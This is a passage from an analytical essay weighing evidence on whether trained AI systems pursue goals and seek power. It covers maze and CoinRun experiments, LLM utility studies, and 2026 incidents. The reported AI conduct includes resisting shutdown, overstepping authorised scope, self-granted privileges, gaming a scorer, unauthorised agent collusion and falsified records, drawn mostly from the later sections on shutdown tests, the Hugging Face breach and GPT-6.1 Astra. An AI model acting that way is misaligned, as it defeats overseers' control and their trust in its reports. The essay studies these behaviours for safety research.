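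A claim about a system's goals can easily pass one half of this test and fail the other. Every system maximises some utility function over entire histories, even a robot that only twitches, so knowing this doesn't help predict what a system will do. The claim that a system maximises its training reward would predict a great deal, but Turner sees little reason to believe it. Applying the 2021 theorems to trained systems runs into the same lack of support, because the theorems predict what an agent will tend to do only given a goal and a reason to think the agent pursues it optimally.

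In "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents", Krakovna and Kramar tried to show that power-seeking incentives are both probable (likely to arise in trained agents) and predictive (useful for predicting how those agents will behave in new situations). Turner thought they had shown only that the incentives are predictive.

Krakovna also defended formal work in general. Turner had told another commenter that it is better to be informal and right than formal and wrong. Krakovna replied that it is hard to tell whether an informal claim is right, while one can at least find out that a formal claim is wrong. She also complained that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them. Turner answered that people could still check his prediction about the maze-solving network, even though the reasoning behind it was informal, but he agreed that his theory of how training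 shapes motivations needed more precision.

Turner's prediction is better evidence about that network than any of the theorems, because it was about what training would produce. But his papers also illustrate Krakovna's point, since he and his co-authors stated their assumptions exactly, which let critics, including Turner himself, identify the ones that trained systems are unlikely to meet.

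## Experiments on what small trained agents learn to pursue

Turner could test his prediction about the mouse because a maze is small enough to see which of two goals the mouse is heading for. In other experiments, researchers also train an agent in situations where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then test it in situations where they lead to different behaviour.

### The coin and the end of the level

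CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

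The reward was correct throughout training. Going right and getting the coin earned the same amount, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time. But the training method also produces a "critic", which predicts future reward, and the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The critic's values therefore favoured stopping at the wall, but the part of the system that chose the moves took the agent past it. This fits poorly with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training gives an agent a goal, because although some reward function fits the agent's movements, it isn't the one that the critic suggests.

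*CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares its name with the game, repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that ignored the coin, and the researchers thought it plausible that even this gain came from being good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

### Keys, shields and trees

In another game from the study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited its reward. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the pictures in the corner of the screen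 that showed the keys it already had.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a similar result with an agent that could protect itself. The agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which would destroy one monster, but it received no reward for picking them up. One version was trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. A version trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

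Their tree-cutting agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it could chop well, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, it drove them extinct.

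This agent stayed in one environment and kept learning there, and it created the unfamiliar situation itself by chopping down trees. Thorstad's description of it as carrying a habit from tree-rich environments into new ones is therefore not quite accurate. The 2023 shutdown theorem doesn't cover cases like this agent's, because its proof requires the training situations and the new ones to be cut off from each other.

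Shah and colleagues also describe an unintended case. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could see its score.

### How much variety it takes

If the problem is that two goals coincide in training, developers can add training situations where the goals differ. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at going for the coin.

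*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler versions of the cheese and keys games and varies this percentage from zero upwards. The table gives the approximate percentage at which ordinary training starts to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Unintended goal | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go right | 2% (the smallest share above zero that was tried) |
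| Cheese usually in a corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Their explanation starts from the fact that training never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent, which may fail nearly every time the cheese is somewhere else.

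An agent that walks past the cheese in 1% of its training levels isn't acting optimally for the reward its developers used. Oddly, the training-compatible goal set therefore excludes that reward but includes "go to the corner".

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't, so a program that selects for high regret will keep choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the available levels separated the two goals. The most flexible version worked at every percentage above zero, down to 0.001%, but only when it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score in the keys game, it did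 worse than ordinary training.

These results complicate Thorstad's claim that mistakes become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments. The repeat of the CoinRun experiment used 100,000 different levels, and the agent still learned to go right because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Variety helps when it includes situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior, and a person or program has to find those situations. Moving a piece of cheese is also much easier than staging a situation in which an AI system could really escape its developers' control.

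### Goals from earlier training

Most of these experiments cover one goal at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across many agents. They trained 12 agents to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second kind, which gave them 108 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

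They then tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

These agents had fairly consistent preferences about things they had never had to choose between, which gives some support to the theorems' picture of agents with goals. This consistency doesn't count against a random draw of goals, because an agent that valued objects at random would also choose consistently. But the agents favoured objects that shared features with the ones they had been trained to find, which is evidence against a random draw. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

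An agent can also favour colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests. We can therefore expect a trained agent to pursue something that resembles its old target, but we can't know in advance which features the two will share.

Brown and Young's agents also kept valuing features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object didn't have those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise. The order of the two stages could change which features an agent ended up valuing. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model that tracks a few hidden variables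 during training. The predictions also held for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model.

This predictability counts against weighting all possible goals equally, but it is only partly reassuring. If larger systems behave similarly, training a system to accept correction may leave an earlier goal in place.

### Inside the maze network

Turner and his co-workers later analysed the internals of the network whose behaviour he had predicted (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so the corner attracted it strongly, but usually less than the cheese did.

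Someone who always guessed "cheese" would thus be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three facts about the maze: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the choice point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This is strange, because if the mouse put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, its choice would depend on how many steps it had to walk but not on how close the cheese was through a wall. Seeing cheese nearby seems to set off cheese-seeking, which is closer to Belrose and Pope's picture of context-triggered habits than to an agent that looks up the value of each outcome.

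The network also contained something goal-like. By inspection, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one number out of 32,768 could often send the mouse to a spot the researchers had picked.

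Editing these channels didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must have been tracking it too. The channels are a little like the slot for a goal that Byrnes described, but they hold a place to look for cheese, and the network can override them. Redirecting a trained network by editing it also differs from retargetability in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, which concerns the effect of changing the reward and training again.

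### Simple functions and simple goals

It is harder to measure whether networks favour simple goals, but there is good evidence that they favour simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so one can write it as a string of 128 output bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings.

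They measured a function's complexity by how well its string of outputs compresses, using a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. A function that copies the first bit of its input produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, a string that compresses to a very short one, while a string of coin flips hardly compresses. They then set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its measured complexity.

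This is the formula for simplicity weighting, with compressed length used in place of the length of the shortest program. It is evidence against Belrose's view that networks' bias is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity, at least for functions this small.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which nearly cancels the bias toward simple functions, so the network was about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the random parameters from a wider range, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them.

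They also trained the networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training half, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than guessing. When the true function was simple, the network with the strong bias did much better than guessing and clearly better than the one with the weaker bias. Calculations from the random parameter settings also predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. On the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider range of starting parameters again led to more mistakes.

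But these networks labelled inputs and had no goals. If one treats an agent's policy as a function from what it sees to what it does, a bias towards simple functions becomes a bias towards simple policies, but that is not a bias towards simple goals. Winning at chess is a simple goal that needs a very complicated policy. A goal that gives unrelated values to a thousand rooms is complicated, yet if the agent starts in the best room, the very simple policy of staying there is optimal.

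In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" are about equally short when stated as goals. The policies may differ more in complexity, because an agent that always goes right doesn't need to recognise coins. This is a plausible reason why the agent learned to go right, but Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how complex either policy was.

The same reasoning suggests that ignoring a request to stop is simpler than obeying it, since an agent that ignores requests doesn't have to recognise them. If training never includes such requests, a bias towards simple policies gives some reason to expect the agent to carry on when it receives one. Such an agent would also ignore a chance to disable its off switch, so it isn't seeking power.

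### Sampling goals by computer

Other researchers have skipped training and sampled goals directly. In a series of posts on instrumental convergence, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) calculated POWER in grids and mazes by drawing rewards independently from a uniform distribution and averaging the results over many draws.

A short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions and the least in dead ends. A patient agent had the most near the centre of the whole maze. The simplest case is a three-by-three grid in which the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. A very short-sighted agent cares only about its next cell. It has three choices in a corner and five in the centre, so by the k/(k + 1) rule its POWER is 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the centre.

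With γ at 0.99, the agent can reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere with hardly any loss, so its POWER is close to 0.9 everywhere, and the corner and the centre differ by less than 0.01. The coloured maps can make this difference look bigger than it is, because each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest. For an agent this patient, position matters little if it can always walk back, and large differences in POWER come from steps it can't undo, like shutdown.

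Harris and Suo also simulated a human and a more capable AI system in the same grid. When the two had unrelated goals, they still tended to compete for useful positions. Harris and Suo call this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The simulations show what optimal agents with randomly drawn goals would find useful in worlds too complicated to work out by hand. But the researchers chose the distribution the goals were drawn from, so the results don't show whether training produces a similar one.

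### Whether any of the agents sought options or survival

None of the trained agents had the option of avoiding shutdown, so these experiments don't test the main prediction of the theorems. Some of the experiments even rewarded behavior that ended the episode. In CoinRun, the episode ended when the agent got the coin. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 reward for every step before they reached their object, which also ended the episode.

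The tree-cutting agent reduced its own options by cutting down all its trees. It learned to preserve them only after it had lost a great deal of reward by running out.

The agents with the keys and the shields are better candidates, because they gathered resources and protection beyond what their tasks rewarded. But they didn't do so for the reason that instrumental convergence gives. An agent that wants keys only to open chests should stop when it has enough, as should one that wants shields only to survive monsters once the monsters are gone. These agents kept collecting keys and shields, which had been useful in training, after they had stopped being useful.

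These agents resemble the hypothetical agents in Turner's dissertation that come to value survival and resources. Which resources such a system hoards depends on which ones were useful in training. The key-collecting agent's behavior gives us no reason to expect it to collect a new resource it had never needed, but an agent that understood what the resource was good for might collect it at once.

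Valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which an agent can stay at a useful intermediate state or go on to the real goal, after which it must spend a very long time elsewhere before it can reach the goal again. If the goal is worth 20 and getting back to it takes about 100 steps, pursuing it yields about 0.2 per step. An agent whose flawed reward function gives it just 1 per step for staying at the intermediate state therefore does better by never going on to the goal. The example shows what could happen if a more capable agent learned to value things like keys and shields for their own sake. It doesn't explain the behaviour of the earlier agents that collected them, because their reward functions were correct.

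Thorstad says that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the kind that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. That is true of all the experiments in this section. For example, the agent that collected too many keys still opened chests and lost only a little time.

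## What language models trained on human text and feedback pursue

Unlike the small agents, large language models can answer questions about gaining or losing power, and developers now let them work on computers for days at a time. Researchers can therefore compare the preferences these models state with their behavior in staged tests and, since July 2026, in a real incident.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

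Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers presented each of these pairs in both orders and combined the answers, so that a habit of saying "A" would not look like a preference.

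They then looked for a utility function that would produce these answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for answers that vary from one occasion to the next. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If there were no consistent order behind a model's answers, no set of utilities would fit them well.

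The fit improved as models got larger, and circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

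This is good evidence that the answers have a structure, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal. A model that had learned to predict what a polite, well-read assistant would say could answer just as consistently. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the activity inside the larger models, but a network can contain information it doesn't use to make decisions. In the maze-solving network, by contrast, researchers changed the activity of the cheese-tracking channels, and the mouse changed direction.

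As models got larger, their utilities became more alike. If training drew the utilities of 500 outcomes independently around zero, the similarity between two models, on a scale from −1 to 1, would usually be within 0.1 of zero. Mazeika and colleagues think the models are probably alike because developers train them on much of the same text. Whatever the cause, models' stated preferences don't look like random draws. The similarity also means that the 23 models aren't 23 independent samples of what training can produce.

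In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward n months away keeps 1/(1 + kn) of its value. People also tend to discount this way, whereas the power-seeking theorems use exponential discounting. If both curves leave 91% of the value after one month, the hyperbolic one leaves 14% after five years and the exponential one leaves 0.3%. This difference could matter because the 2023 shutdown theorem depends heavily on patience, although answers about money may be weak evidence of how long a model would work towards something.

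No developer would have wanted some of the other results. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, small errors in utility produce large errors in these exchange rates, because the researchers assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. They modeled the utility of N lives as a ln N + b, and fitted a and b separately for each country. If a is 0.25, an error of 0.5 in b changes the rate by a factor of about 7.

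### How far wording affects the answers

Critics often object to such measurements because a model's answers shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing matters, and partly for that reason they combine answers given with the options in both orders. But combining the answers can hide how much the order mattered. Suppose a model always chooses x when x comes first and chooses it 20% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for x, although the model usually picks whichever option comes first.

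Swapping the options also doesn't test other changes in wording. A model might give one consistent set of answers when asked what it would prefer, and a different consistent set when asked what it would do for a customer. Each set would fit a utility function, and we would have no more reason to call one the model's goal than the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison, so the problem may shrink with size. Even so, preferences measured with one template may not hold when the model is writing code or running a business.

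### Whether the measured preferences favour power

To find out whether models valued power, the researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system and compared these scores with the models' utilities. They found a moderate positive correlation for power that doesn't involve force, which did not change with model size. For power gained through physical force, larger models had strongly negative correlations, although some capable models still valued it.

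POWER, as the theorems define it, does not distinguish coercive power from other kinds. An agent that valued power only as a means would mainly care whether that power was effective. The models' dislike of coercion looks more like something learned from human text and feedback. This supports Thorstad's view that training can teach general moral distinctions, but a model that had only learned which answers people approve of would produce the same results.

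Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If the better ending is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, a starting point that leads to the better ending 70% of the time should be worth 7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So these models rate a situation partly by what it is likely to lead to. Instrumental convergence requires this ability, but it also requires an agent that acts on such ratings.

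The most worrying result concerned changes to the model's own values. The researchers added outcomes in which the model would come to prefer the worse of two things, and larger models disliked these outcomes more when the change was more severe. This resembles Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, which tends to keep its desires. But someone who doesn't care about keeping their own values could still object to a future in which an AI system prefers suffering to happiness. The researchers say the result doesn't show current models actively resisting changes.

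They also showed that training can change these preferences. Retraining a model to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a system's behavior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF with a known reward to make the models less toxic, then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained models' harmless outputs with toxic outputs from before training. They adjusted a scoring function until it ranked the harmless text higher, doubling the penalty when it ranked a pair in the wrong order.

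The recovered rewards distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They also worked as training rewards. In one test of the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% after training with the recovered one.

But the researchers got 60 scoring functions from the smaller model, one for each pass through the data. Eight performed about equally well even though they assigned quite different rewards, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers also knew in advance that toxicity was what mattered, whereas someone looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which outputs to compare. And the recovered functions approximated the training reward, which may not be the goal the model learned.

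*IR$^3$* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's responses before and after RLHF without sorting them by hand. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is then

R(x, y) = ln(probability after / probability before) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. For example, suppose training raises the probability of refusing to stop from 1% to 7%. The odds of refusing have risen about sevenfold, so refusing has a reward about 2 higher than complying. If training included a KL penalty, this 2 is the true difference divided by the strength of the penalty. A difference of 1 with a penalty strength of 0.5 would produce the same model as a difference of 0.1 with a strength of 0.05.

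The unknown term c(x) is a bigger obstacle to studying power. It can take any value for each prompt, so the comparison can't show whether the reward was higher in one situation than in another. The comparison can show that training favoured one reply to a shutdown request over another, but not whether the model would rather avoid such requests. POWER concerns which situations an agent would want to be in, and researchers can only learn that by watching choices that lead from one situation to another.

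Another possible check is to compare learned rewards with psychological models of how people infer each other's goals, as *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests. This could help researchers choose between rewards that fit equally well, provided that language models' goals resemble human ones.

### Power-related answers during training

Measuring a finished model can't show which part of its training produced a preference, so Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example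 by running code against tests.

Each version answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark about shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of this kind of reasoning it contained, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as showing it.

| Stage of training | Share of answers that counted | 95% interval |
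|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 questions stopped producing such answers and 3 started to. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different p-values for the decline, all between 0.009 and 0.03. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of RLVR, but the researchers report only these two points and call the result preliminary.

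The size of the decline depends on the cut-off at 0.5. The share of answers above the cut-off fell by more than half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. The peak at step 200 is also doubtful. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers overall and 88% at the end, but on only 55% at the peak, close to the 50% expected if both had labelled answers by coin flip.

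Some questions described the situation in more sinister terms than others, so the researchers checked whether this could explain the results. They labelled 41 of the 76 questions as harmful in tone, and also marked whether each one served a good cause or presented humans as an obstacle. Together these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The decline remained after the researchers removed the pattern in the scores that let a simple classifier recognise the harmful tone. However, this check compares different questions, so it doesn't show how rewording a question would have changed its score.

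This study counts against the idea that task-based reinforcement learning steadily makes models express more interest in power. It provides much less evidence about how such training affects agents that can act, because the model was answering written questions. Also, if its reinforcement learning consisted mostly of checkable problems in mathematics and code, gaining access to other systems would rarely have helped it. The 16 versions come from a single training run, so they show how one model changed but not how often other runs would produce the same result.

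### Shutdown tests and limits on what a model may do

Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would let themselves be shut down partway through a task. A model worked through a series of questions and at some point learned that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. It could do so only by preventing the shutdown from working, so failing to notice the request was not enough to count as resisting.

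Thorstad accepts that the results suggest some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also separates the finding from the stronger claims that some future systems will probably resist in some situations unless developers intervene, and that they will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. Finishing a set of questions after being told to stop doesn't show that a model would do the same when much more is at stake.

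This seems right, but we can still learn something about training from a harmless test. The questions gave the model a task that shutdown would interrupt. If a model has learned to finish tasks whenever it can, it could resist shutdown even in a trivial case without any general desire to survive. To distinguish that habit from a desire to survive, researchers would have to vary whether shutdown interrupts a task, how clearly the instruction to allow it is worded, and what the model stands to lose.

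The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models stay within the limits of an assignment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even though its instructions ruled out every target not on a list.

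The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and warned that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. Still, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and then took it anyway, justifying it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and these runs are some evidence that a model can recognise a rule without being motivated to follow it.

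### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account of why they did this is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI systems.

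Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared, and records of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to pass. They seem to have put learning about the scorer ahead of finding correct solutions. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected the information to be useful and because they tended to help one another. Some also tried to make their records misleading, and whenever METR saw them give a reason,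 it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

They already had a way to produce the answers, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives figures for the second pattern. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were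 also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that agents probed the limits of their computer environment more often as training went on. In one task, when the tools an agent was supposed to use proved inadequate, the agent gave itself extra privileges, completed the task and received a reward. This fits Turner's account of how reward works. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

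These findings needn't conflict with the decline in the OLMo model. OpenAI's agents had tools and sometimes got more reward by going beyond their limits. If that explains the different results, the effect of task-based training depends on what the tasks reward, and neither study shows what such training does in general.

The number of agents involved can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Of 533 agents that were already using the channel well before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. But OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, and METR's records cover only those that used the channel. If there were 20,000 agents in all, 1,200 would be 6% of them. Most of the activity also came from copies of one internal model. As evidence about which goals training produces, 700 copies of one network are closer to one observation than to 700. If the only training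 run observed shows some behaviour, the usual 95% standard rules out only that fewer than 5% of such runs would show it. People also studied this run because something had gone wrong, so it may not be typical.

METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and says those agents were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks it would help to leave out parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

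### OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays the report, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

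The model had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. One would expect this if training rewards finished work, and the prediction doesn't require counting possible goals. An agent that meets an obstacle can stop, ask, or find a way round it. Rewarding completion favours finding a way round unless training also penalises going too far.

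These reports don't include how often the model overstepped, so they can't be used to compare it with other models. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the retrained model stays within its limits in unfamiliar situations without becoming much less persistent, that will be evidence that developers can redirect this behaviour as well as produce it. If it behaves well only in situations like those in its training, there will be more reason to worry about generalisation.

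### Goals that training shaped, or habits and role-play

The agents in the July incident may have sought access and information as means to a goal that training had given them, passing the test. This reading explains why the trouble was concentrated in tasks that agents couldn't solve, since an agent that can pass by ordinary means has less reason to look for other ways. OpenAI says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since these things would help with many different tasks.

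One of the main coordinating agents also seems to have wanted access to Hugging Face's systems as a means to an end. It hoped they might offer a way to change its task, and when its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR notes, however, that the agent's record ends soon afterwards and that it may just have run out of budget. The key-collecting agent in the earlier experiments, by contrast, kept gathering keys it couldn't use.

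The other reading is that the agents followed habits and played along with their situation. They had learned to probe their environment and to cooperate, and the shared channel triggered both habits at once. They began to describe themselves as a "swarm" or a "collective", as AI systems in fiction might. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. These differences are hard to explain by a single fixed goal that every copy of the model shared.

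The effect of the setting supports the same conclusion. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test. Using the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Because the change is so large, a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to how the model behaves in another. A model with a fixed goal might also behave differently, though, if the new instructions changed what would achieve that goal.

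The agents' attitude to their own survival also fits poorly with the simplest version of the power-seeking argument. According to METR, some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and a number of them crashed or ended their own runs as a result. An agent that valued staying active for its own sake, or that cared only about its own score, wouldn't do this. An agent might do it if it wanted copies of itself to succeed, or if it had learned to help whoever asked.

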